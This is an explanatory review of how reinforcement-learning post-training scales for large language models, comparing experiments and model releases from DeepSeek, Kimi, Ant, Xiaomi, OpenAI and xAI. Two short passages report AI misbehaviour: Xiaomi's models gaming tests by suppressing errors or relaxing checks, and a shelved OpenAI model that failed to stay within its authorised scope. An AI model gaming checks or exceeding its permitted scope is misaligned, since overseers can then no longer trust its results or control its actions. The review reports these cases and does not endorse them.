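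Even if there is a ceiling, early data may not show where it is. Khatri and colleagues also fitted their longest run with a power law, the usual formula for pretraining. The power law put the ceiling at 100% when they used the scores from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and at 74% when they left out the scores before 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run did level off at about 65%. They had restricted the S-shaped fit to ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could not have given 100%, but 64.5% is well inside those limits.

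Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive the straight line as a close-up of the S-shaped curve. At any point, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is

b = B × ln 10 × (share of the possible gain already made) × (gain still to come)

The imaginary model gains 23 points per tenfold increase in hours at 10,000 hours, 8 points at 100,000 and less than 1 point at a million. A straight line on a chart therefore shows that a model is still improving, but it is no evidence that the model will keep improving at the same rate.

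### Models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

To measure the effect of size, researchers have to train many models in the same way. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this with seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They tracked L, the share of test problems a model gets wrong, and found that it followed

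log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the height of the line for each size. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently a model learns, since ten times as much compute multiplies its errors by 10^(−k). The slope grows with size, but towards a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

For the base models, one of their fits gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows what those values imply, including for a model much larger than any they trained.

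| Parameters | Errors removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10% | 2.5 million times |
| 32 billion | 20% | 1,400 times |
| 72 billion | 23% | 430 times |
| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 26% | 180 times |

Larger models learn more from the same amount of training compute, but most of the advantage comes by 72 billion parameters. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters more than doubles the share of errors that a tenfold increase in compute removes, while going from 72 billion to a trillion adds only 3 percentage points to that share. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because each training step uses less compute on a smaller model, so the 32-billion model could take more steps.

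Fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters, the law predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well. That model is only a little more than twice the size of the 32-billion one, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 14 times larger still. The models could also write only 4,096 tokens per attempt, less than a third of what Khatri and colleagues allowed, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning to use long reasoning.

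This law does not allow improvement to level off before errors reach zero, so it has the same weakness as the straight line. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues try an S-shaped curve that estimates the total gain possible for each model. Using data from the first 30% of training, they estimate gains of 7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19 for 7 billion, 25 for 14 billion, 33 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. Here too, the benefit of size flattens after 32 billion. The largest model may have had less to gain on this test because it started with fewer errors.

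Gains also depend on the model family. The same kind of law fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but with a lower limit. For instruction-tuned models, the fits imply that even an infinitely large Llama would remove only 19% of its errors with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 26% for Qwen. One plausible reason is that the two families were pretrained differently.

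Repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using fresh problems for the same total amount of training, so a shortage of problems was not an immediate obstacle. Repeating the set 100 times led to overfitting, in which a model gets better at its training problems but worse at new ones.

### What longer pretraining changes

Shen and colleagues trained small language models on chess so that they could control both model size and pretraining. Comparisons of finished models can't separate the two, because model families also differ in their data. Each chess game is written as text, with four tokens per move and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. In pretraining, the models learned to continue human games from the website Lichess. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they were trained on puzzles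 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

The main experiment has 36 reinforcement learning (RL) runs, starting from models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters that the researchers had pretrained for different lengths of time. A model's pretraining loss, its error in predicting human moves, predicted very well how it would do on puzzles after RL, and the predictions improved as RL compute increased. At the highest level of RL compute, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score, with a correlation of 0.99.

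Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster as RL compute increased. In the fitted law, a model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gains about 1.7 points more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The number of parameters had a weaker effect.

For the smallest model, the runs were long enough to estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, depending mostly on pretraining loss. So at a fixed size, more pretraining raised the starting point, the speed of learning and the ceiling.

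Pretraining is not always the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the total is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little on a weak model. As the total grows, the best share for reinforcement learning rises, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Their fitted law gives a share of about 20% at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680 million. Splits close to the best one produce almost the same scores.

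For comparison, according to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If language models follow the chess pattern, which is far from certain, there was room for much more reinforcement learning.

### Easy and hard puzzles

How much size and pretraining help depends on the difficulty of the test. On moderately hard puzzles, the better-pretrained models gained more from each tenfold increase in compute. On the easiest ones, the two largest models soon got close to their maximum and then gained less than weaker models. Whether training looks nearly finished can therefore depend on which problems are used to test it.

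The models also differed in what they learned. If reinforcement learning only sharpened a model's existing preferences, it would raise all the model's move probabilities to the same power and rescale them to add up to 100%, which would keep the moves in the same order. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Shen and colleagues found that the best-fitting power accounted for only 17% of the change in a 50-million-parameter model.

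On easy puzzles, post-training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move while the correct one stayed out of the top three. This mixture helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved in the larger models even as pass@1 rose.

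The promoted moves are weak evidence against the view that reinforcement learning finds nothing new. A move with a probability of 4% would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so the model could already find it. Models also came to consider more and better candidate moves, but they still rarely worked out long lines.

Chess is much narrower than language, so the researchers repeated the test on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 versions from one pretraining run, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with lower pretraining loss again reached higher final scores, and those pretrained for longer improved faster. All 14 versions were the same size, so the test supports the chess result about pretraining but not the one about model size.

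### Starting reinforcement learning during pretraining

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes an experiment on how much pretraining a model needs before practice helps at all. The researchers pretrained another 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They saved copies at several points during pretraining and trained each copy on mathematics problems until it stopped improving. Some copies received only reinforcement learning, some only supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and some fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

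Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early, raising pass@1 on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. After about 10 billion tokens, it gave a higher pass@1 than supervised fine-tuning and matched the two combined, even though the model had never seen a worked solution from the training set.

The 18% is the best result from four training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Before 10 billion tokens, some of these runs produced no improvement. Their scores on the training problems were nearly identical to those of the successful runs, so a developer watching only those scores would not have noticed the failure. In the failed runs, the model had apparently learned superficial patterns that did not carry over to new problems.

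On MATH, a harder test made up of competition problems, reinforcement learning improved every copy by 5% to 10% but never matched supervised fine-tuning. The harder the task, the more a model seems to need examples or further pretraining before it can learn from its own attempts.

The experiment is also relevant to the pass@k dispute. When the developers applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, which is the usual pattern. When they applied it directly to a pretrained copy of the model, both rose. They explain the difference by suggesting that fine-tuning on the same problems had already taught the model most of the solutions it could otherwise have discovered. If that is right, some of the apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from the fine-tuning that precedes it.

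Giving the model 64 attempts at each problem during training usually led to about the same final score as giving it 5, even on problems the model rarely solved. Khatri and colleagues similarly found little difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when the total number of attempts per training step stayed the same.

Large models have had far more pretraining than these early copies. Kimi K2 was pretrained on about 475 tokens per active parameter, or 15 per total parameter, while the instability in the small model ended at about 10 tokens per parameter. Too little pretraining is unlikely to stop a trillion-parameter model from learning at all during post-training, though it may still limit the model's performance on hard tasks.

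### The best model size in games

Game-playing programs allow a cleaner test of model size, because many of them learn entirely by reinforcement learning. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained networks of many sizes on two video games, the spaceship shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. For each compute budget, they looked for the network size that played best. A larger network can learn more from each frame, but each frame takes more computation to process, so the network sees fewer frames within the same budget.

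The best network size grew roughly in proportion to C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 2.7 times as large and sees about 3.7 times as many frames. With 100 times the compute, it is more than 7 times as large. Increasing training while keeping the network the same size therefore moves further and further from the best use of compute.

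The Qwen models showed a similar trade-off, with the 32-billion-parameter model leading at small budgets. But the game networks started from random weights, whereas a company that wants a larger language model has to pretrain it first, so changing size is much more expensive than the game results suggest.

Zheng and colleagues measured playing strength with a version of Elo that compares the scores of each pair of programs on the same set of game levels. Elo rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. Average game scores were much harder to predict. In earlier studies of AlphaZero on board games, Andy Jones (2021) and Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros (2022) also found that Elo rises predictably with training compute. Jones found that this relationship changes in a regular way with the size of the game.

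These straight lines don't contradict the S-shaped curve for language models. Elo has no maximum, because it depends on the odds of winning, which can grow without limit as the chance of winning approaches 100%. In the formula with the ceiling, setting R₀ to 0 and A to 1 gives

R / (1 − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

so the logarithm of the odds of success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Steady progress in Elo can therefore look like a flattening curve when someone plots it as a pass rate. A ceiling well below 100%, like the 64.5% in the longest language-model run, is a more serious sign that learning has stopped, unless many of the remaining problems are faulty.

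Zheng and colleagues fitted their scaling laws for the two games on compute budgets up to 10^17 operations, and the laws predicted the results at 10^18 fairly well. At 10^19 operations, though, the networks were about 80 Elo points weaker than predicted in both games. Progress may have been slowing, or the one network size they tried at that budget may not have been the best.

Craftax also produced an exception. As the compute budget grew, a larger network first beat a smaller one, then lost to it, then beat it again. While the smaller network was ahead, the networks were learning to enter a dungeon instead of fighting enemies. The researchers suspect that replacing one skill with another takes less capacity than adding a skill, so the smaller network could benefit from seeing more of the game. They doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

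### The distance to a trillion parameters

None of these experiments comes close to a trillion total parameters.

| Study | Largest model trained by reinforcement learning | A trillion is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 109 billion total, 17 billion active | 9 times |
| Tan and colleagues | 72 billion | 14 times |
| *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* | 1 billion | 1,000 times |
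| Shen and colleagues, mathematics | 1 billion | 1,000 times |
| Shen and colleagues, chess | 680 million | 1,500 times |

The game networks have no place in the table, since they are not language models and start without any pretraining.

Trillion-parameter models are closer to the tested range when measured by active parameters. Kimi K2 uses 32.6 billion for each token, which is between Scout's 17 billion and the 72 billion of the largest Qwen model. Existing experiments therefore cover models like K2 if the gains from reinforcement learning depend mainly on active parameters, but K2 is far outside the tested range if they depend on total parameters. Nobody has determined which is true, because Tan and colleagues used only models that activate all their parameters, and Khatri and colleagues tested just one mixture-of-experts model.

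Extrapolation also assumes that the fitted law keeps the same form beyond the fitted range, and the chess results show that errors can grow quickly. When Shen and colleagues predicted the runs of each model size from those of the other sizes, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, which was only 3.4 times as large as the next largest.

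The training method also has to keep working as models get larger. GSPO, one algorithm that Khatri and colleagues tried, sometimes broke down partway through a run. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they could recover by restarting from an earlier point, but on Scout the breakdowns kept coming back. A trillion-parameter model may have problems that curves from smaller models would not predict. It would also start with scores much closer to the maximum on the tests in these studies, so researchers would need harder problems to measure its curve.

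## Large models compared before and after more post-training

The scaling experiments used models with far fewer than a trillion parameters, but several developers have published scores for larger models at successive stages of post-training. If two models share a base model, the difference in their scores should come from post-training. These comparisons are the closest we have to a direct test of how much post-training can add at this size.

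Few pairs of models differ only in post-training. Developers often change several things at once, as happened between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. They may add pretraining between versions, and the later model usually writes longer answers. Nearly all the scores also come from the developers themselves.

### DeepSeek's models from one base

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, and R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

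According to DeepSeek's report on R1, R1-Zero's training raised the base model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. V3, which had ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%, and R1 scored 79.8%. V3 isn't a pure "before" model, because DeepSeek had already used examples from an early R1-type model in its post-training (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what pretraining used.

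In May 2025 DeepSeek released R1-0528, a version of R1 with more post-training on the same base model. According to its model card, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 87.5% on AIME 2025 and from 41.7% to 79.4% on HMMT, a harder student competition. The average answer to an AIME problem grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. The score on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, fell from 30.1% to 27.8%.

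The next versions had extra pretraining, which in total came to about 12% of V3's original pretraining. V3.1 added about 840 billion tokens, mainly to handle longer texts. V3.2 added another 944 billion to train the network to attend to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them, which reduces the compute needed for long answers.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the second addition with V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. This model combined the new base with the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1. V3.2-Exp scored 89.3% on AIME 2025 and 79.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 88.4% and 80.7% for V3.1-Terminus. The 944 billion tokens made the model cheaper to run but hardly any better, so the later improvement from V3.2-Exp to V3.2 must come almost entirely from post-training.

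*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek post-trained the model. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist in each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. Training the final model on the specialists' answers brought it almost to their level, and more reinforcement learning closed the rest of the gap. The post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. For some of the tasks, an AI agent built 1,827 practice environments, and DeepSeek kept only tasks that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. V3.2 scored 93.1% on AIME 2025. On HMMT it scored 92.5%, compared with 83.6% for V3.2-Exp.

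DeepSeek also trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale on reasoning problems alone, with a weaker penalty for long answers. It scored 96.0% on AIME 2025 and 99.2% on HMMT, but used about 40% more tokens than V3.2 on both.

Longer answers explain only part of the improvement. R1-0528 and Speciale both used about 23,000 tokens per AIME problem, yet Speciale made a third as many errors. V3.2 beat R1-0528 by 5.6 points while using 16,000 tokens. Post-training was still improving the reasoning itself at 671 billion parameters, more than a year after V3's pretraining ended. V3.1's extra pretraining may also have contributed, but DeepSeek published no similar test of its effect.

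Broad knowledge barely improved. R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the later R1-0528 and V3.2 both scored 85.0%.

### Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI first post-trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 to answer without long reasoning, then released K2 Thinking in November 2025. The Kimi Team's report gives K2 49.5% on AIME 2025, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists K2 Thinking at 94.5%. The 45-point gain is the largest for any trillion-parameter model with published scores from before and after further post-training.

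However, the Kimi Team limited K2's answers to 8,192 tokens in most tests, while K2 Thinking used an average of 24,000 on AIME problems. The comparison therefore includes at least a roughly threefold increase in inference compute. K2 probably couldn't have made good use of the extra tokens without the additional post-training, but no published test shows this.

The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, where K2's score rose from 65.8% to 71.3%. K2 could already work through those tasks in many steps. Moonshot has not disclosed how much RL compute it used.

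Later Kimi models don't isolate the effect of more post-training. Kimi K2.5 is the same size as K2, but *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, recently updated) reports that it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Moonshot's model card describes this as further pretraining of the K2 base, which would roughly double the total number of pretraining tokens. K2.6 scored 86.0% on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, against 78.6% for K2 Thinking, but we can't tell which kind of training produced the difference. The much larger Kimi K3 has a different base model.

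### Ling-1T and Ring-1T

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, built two models on Ling-1T-base, which has a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active. Ling-1T answers fairly directly, while Ring-1T reasons at length. Ring-1T started from the base model, not from Ling-1T.

*Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how Ant trained Ring-1T. Ant first fine-tuned the base model on long worked solutions, nearly half of them in mathematics. It then applied RLVR to mathematics, code, science and logic, with 480 problems per step, 8 attempts at each problem, and up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. After that, it used a shorter kind of reinforcement learning for general requests.

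Ring-1T scored 93.4% on AIME 2025. Ling-1T scored 70.4%, according to Ant's announcement, using an average of just over 4,000 tokens per problem. The 23-point difference is smaller than Kimi's, largely because Ling-1T was already better at mathematics than K2. This difference measures the combined effect of the long worked solutions and the reinforcement learning.

Even so, Ring-1T's larger total parameter count didn't make it more knowledgeable than DeepSeek-V3.1. In Ant's own tests, Ring-1T scored 78.6% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 82.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Models of roughly similar size can differ a great deal in what they learned during pretraining.

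### Reinforcement learning alone at a trillion parameters

Ring-1T was trained on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning directly to a newer Ant base model with a trillion total parameters (63 billion active) and to a smaller model with 104 billion (7.4 billion active). As training progressed, they raised the limit on answer length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

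After 3,600 steps, the large model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. The small one scored only about 71% and 64% after 5,200 steps. Size therefore made a big difference, but Tang and colleagues don't list the base models' scores, so it is unclear how much of the final gap existed before training.

The researchers then tried the loop that optimists hope for, in which a model learns from its own best work. For each problem, they kept the shortest correct solution from several attempts and had the model remove redundant parts. They trained the original base model on these shortened solutions, and it did better than the model that wrote them. More reinforcement learning improved it further.

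| Stage | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from the base | 83.3% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| Base retrained on the shortened solutions | 87.3% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Further reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 78.1% | 72.7% |

This is good evidence that the loop can work at a trillion parameters without a stronger teacher, but it covers only one turn of the loop, and a checker with reference answers chose the solutions. Tang and colleagues also attribute the improvement partly to more stable training, which has little to do with intelligence. The long first stage had built up small numerical mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights, and starting again from the base removed them.

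A final stage taught the model to work within three length limits. On AIME 2026 it scored 68.8% with about 2,400 tokens per answer, 90.8% with 8,100 and 91.4% with 20,800, so nearly all of the gain from longer reasoning came by 8,100 tokens. Without such limits, reinforcement learning made answers longer even on problems the model already solved every time.

When Tang and colleagues trained the smaller model on the trillion-parameter model's solutions, it scored 77.2% on AIME 2025, nearly 14 points higher than after its own reinforcement learning.

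#### What happened to pass@1024

Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024, which rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that reinforcement learning first gives the model new ways to solve problems and then makes it use them more reliably.

This differs from the results of Yue and colleagues on smaller models, where pass@k at a large k mostly fell. The rise is moderately good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a large base model can do. But Tang and colleagues don't specify whether the curve comes from their large or small model, and a base model can also fail all 1,024 attempts at a problem it can solve because it seldom formats its answers properly.

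They also argue that pretrained knowledge is a "rigid upper bound", because reinforcement learning cannot invent a mathematical technique missing from the pretraining data. Their experiment doesn't test that claim. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes nearly the opposite position, that post-training is limited to drawing out existing ability only when developers do little of it. This is more a forecast about heavier post-training than a result, although the DeepSeek series gives it some support.

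### What a $2.6 million run added to MiMo

The best account of a large 2026 post-training run is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. It describes MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion total parameters and 42 billion active, and the smaller Flash, which has 310 billion total and 15 billion active. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

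At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, 68% of which involved coding. The attempts averaged well over 100,000 tokens because most tasks required long work with software tools. On DeepSWE, a test of lengthy software development, Pro's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and Flash's from 48.7% to 65.7%, while token use also rose.

Flash gained 17 points and Pro, the larger model, gained 14. Pro still scored higher afterward because it had started with a higher score. Both runs reduced their model's failures by almost the same proportion, about a third.

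Xiaomi doesn't give the cost of pretraining, but DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough estimate. V3's training cost about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*. Pro has slightly more active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as V3, so at DeepSeek's efficiency its pretraining would have cost nearly $13 million. Reinforcement learning would have added about a fifth to that. The 30 steps that Xiaomi charts used around 100 billion tokens, 0.3% as many as pretraining, so each reinforcement learning token would have cost dozens of times more than a pretraining token.

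#### Before the reinforcement learning began

The previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had the same total and active parameter counts as V2.6-Pro, and Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* model card lists 27 trillion tokens of pretraining. Xiaomi had already credited the earlier model's coding ability to more post-training compute, but that model scored 19.0% on DeepSWE, compared with 71.9% for V2.6-Pro at the finish.

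About 39 points of V2.6-Pro's 53-point gain came before reinforcement learning began, bringing its score to 58.4%. The expensive reinforcement learning run added about 14 more. A final round of distillation, meant to broaden the model's abilities, then lowered the score by less than a point.

The 3 trillion extra tokens of pretraining, which added images and sound, probably contributed little to the improvement before the run. Between pretraining and post-training, Xiaomi also trained the model on material that included records of AI agents doing coding, research and office tasks. A short round of supervised fine-tuning followed. The report doesn't show how much each stage contributed to the 39-point improvement. If stronger models produced the records, much of the improvement could be distillation. Comparing only the finished models can therefore overstate the contribution of reinforcement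 learning.

#### Keeping a trillion-parameter run stable

Xiaomi's run also shows one way training can go wrong at this size. When reinforcement learning was free to change the router that assigns tokens to experts, the router sent very few tokens to a growing share of experts. That share rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps in the layer Xiaomi examined. Putting the original router back restored the balance without lowering scores, so the experts were undamaged. Xiaomi then froze the router, and training continued normally.

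In an experiment on Flash, models rewarded only for passing tests increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors or relaxed checks. Xiaomi used a second model to compare the attempts at each task and shift more of the reward to the cleaner solutions. The resulting programs were smaller and easier to maintain, and the pass rate kept improving for longer.

### The gains side by side

Scores are for AIME 2025 unless otherwise noted. "Errors removed" is the gain as a share of the problems the earlier model got wrong, which makes it fairer to compare models that start at different levels.

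| Step | Total and active parameters | Extra pretraining | RL compute disclosed | Before | After | Gain in points | Errors removed | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 base to R1-Zero (AIME 2024) | 671 billion, 37 billion | None | Under 5% of pretraining | 15.6% | 77.9% | 62.3 | 74% | About 500 to 9,000 or more |
| R1 to R1-0528 | Same | None | No | 70.0% | 87.5% | 17.5 | 58% | 12,000 to 23,000 |
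| V3.2-Exp to V3.2 | Same | None reported | Over 10% of pretraining, in total | 89.3% | 93.1% | 3.8 | 36% | 16,000 after |
| V3.2 to Speciale | Same | None | No | 93.1% | 96.0% | 2.9 | 42% | 16,000 to 23,000 |
| K2 to K2 Thinking | 1 trillion, 32 billion | Not disclosed | No | 49.5% | 94.5% | 45.0 | 89% | At most 8,192 to 24,000 |
| Ling-1T to Ring-1T | 1 trillion, 50 billion | None | No | 70.4% | 93.4% | 23.0 | 78% | About 4,000 before |
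| Ring-Zero, retrained on own solutions | 1 trillion, 63 billion | None | No | 83.3% | 87.3% | 4.0 | 24% | Shorter |
| Ring-Zero, further reinforcement learning | Same | None | No | 87.3% | 91.6% | 4.3 | 34% | Not given |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (DeepSWE) | 1.02 trillion, 42 billion | None during the run | $2.6 million | 58.4% | 72.6% | 14.2 | 34% | Longer |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (DeepSWE) | 310 billion, 15 billion | None during the run | $0.9 million | 48.7% | 65.7% | 17.0 | 33% | Longer |

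The largest gains come when a model first learns to reason at length, which can happen only once. Later steps add fewer points but still remove between a quarter and more than half of the remaining errors. The gains at the end of the DeepSeek series are therefore small partly because the test had become too easy. The step from V3.2-Exp to V3.2 added 8.9 points on HMMT, compared with 3.8 on the easier test.

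These figures don't measure the return per unit of compute, because developers rarely disclose the RL compute used for a single step. V3.2's budget was at least twice R1's as a share of pretraining, but DeepSeek used it for many fields besides mathematics.

### Olympiad results from known base models

On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, V3.2-Speciale scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, with full marks on the first five of the six problems and none on the sixth. Ring-1T solved four problems on its first attempt, which corresponds to a silver medal, and produced a nearly complete proof of another on its third. On the sixth problem, it answered 4,048 instead of the correct 2,112.

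These results show that a base model the size of V3's is large enough to reach gold-level mathematics with enough post-training. They don't measure how much the additional post-training helped, because neither developer reports how an earlier model on the same base did under the same conditions. Those conditions matter because both developers used more inference compute than a single answer would take. DeepSeek used methods from an earlier project on writing and checking proofs, and Ant ran Ring-1T in a system of cooperating agents.

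Speciale also reached gold-medal level in programming. It solved 10 of the 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and would have placed second. DeepSeek says it did not train the model specifically for that contest.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models allow a different comparison, between a large pretraining run with little reasoning training and a smaller one with much more. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest pretrained model at the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute overall than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI suggested that post-training had begun to give more improvement for the money than pretraining, and it expected later models to use more compute again.

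GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on GPQA in OpenAI's launch figures, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists GPT-5 at 85.7%. But GPT-4.5 did better at recalling facts, scoring 62.5% on SimpleQA, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives about 55% for the reasoning version without web access.

This fits the DeepSeek results, in which post-training improved reasoning far more than factual recall. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's base, GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also have different base models. GPT-5 also used about 8,000 tokens per GPQA question, whereas GPT-4.5 answered without a long reasoning stage. A better test would apply GPT-5's post-training to GPT-4.5's base, but OpenAI has published no scores for such a model.

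### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 3 and Grok 4 are a closer match, since both are reportedly based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. When it launched Grok 4, xAI said it had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as before.

In xAI's own figures, the gain on GPQA looks modest, from 84.6% for Grok 3 with reasoning turned on to about 88% for Grok 4. On AIME 2025, Grok 3 scored 93.3% when it answered each problem 64 times and xAI took the most common answer, while Grok 4 scored 91.7% with single answers. The extra training seems to have made one attempt nearly as accurate as a vote among 64. Users would then need far fewer attempts for similar accuracy, but this is weak evidence that Grok 4 could solve problems that Grok 3 could not.

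Scores on both tests were also close to the maximum, so a larger improvement would barely have shown. xAI has not published enough detail to confirm that the two models started from exactly the same weights.

### Why 2026 frontier scores can't be credited to either stage

Developers have disclosed much less about the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September, or how it divided the training compute. A very high score could come from a larger base model, more reinforcement learning, better data, longer reasoning, or distillation from a private model, and outsiders can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

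The software around a model also affects its performance. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results from the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Using the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working text.

In Xiaomi's tests, the open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 71.9% on DeepSWE, close to 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reaching that level on this test therefore doesn't require a base model with more than about a trillion total parameters.

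On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, Pro scored 47.9%, against 70.0% for Opus 5 and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The closed models may have larger base models, but only 4% of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning tasks concerned cybersecurity, so more training on such tasks might also close the gap. Size seems to matter on this test, since the smaller Flash scored 25.3%, about half of Pro's score, although it was only 4 points behind on DeepSWE.

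### What developers are spending on

Developers know their own training curves, so their decisions offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold during a safety review and restarted it on August 28, 2026. OpenAI probably expected a worthwhile gain from the run, but the decision doesn't show how large a gain it expected or whether the base model was new.

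A month later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope. This is a control problem, not evidence that training had stopped improving the model. OpenAI could still apply different or additional reinforcement learning to the same base model.

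Other companies are building larger base models. Moonshot nearly tripled its total parameter count for Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places K3 very near the frontier at release, and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents. Although K2 had improved so much through post-training, Moonshot evidently thought a larger base model was worth the cost.

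*DeepSeek-V3.2* suggests that a larger reinforcement learning budget could improve the model's reasoning further. It also acknowledges that the model knows less about the world than leading closed models, a gap DeepSeek planned to close with more pretraining.
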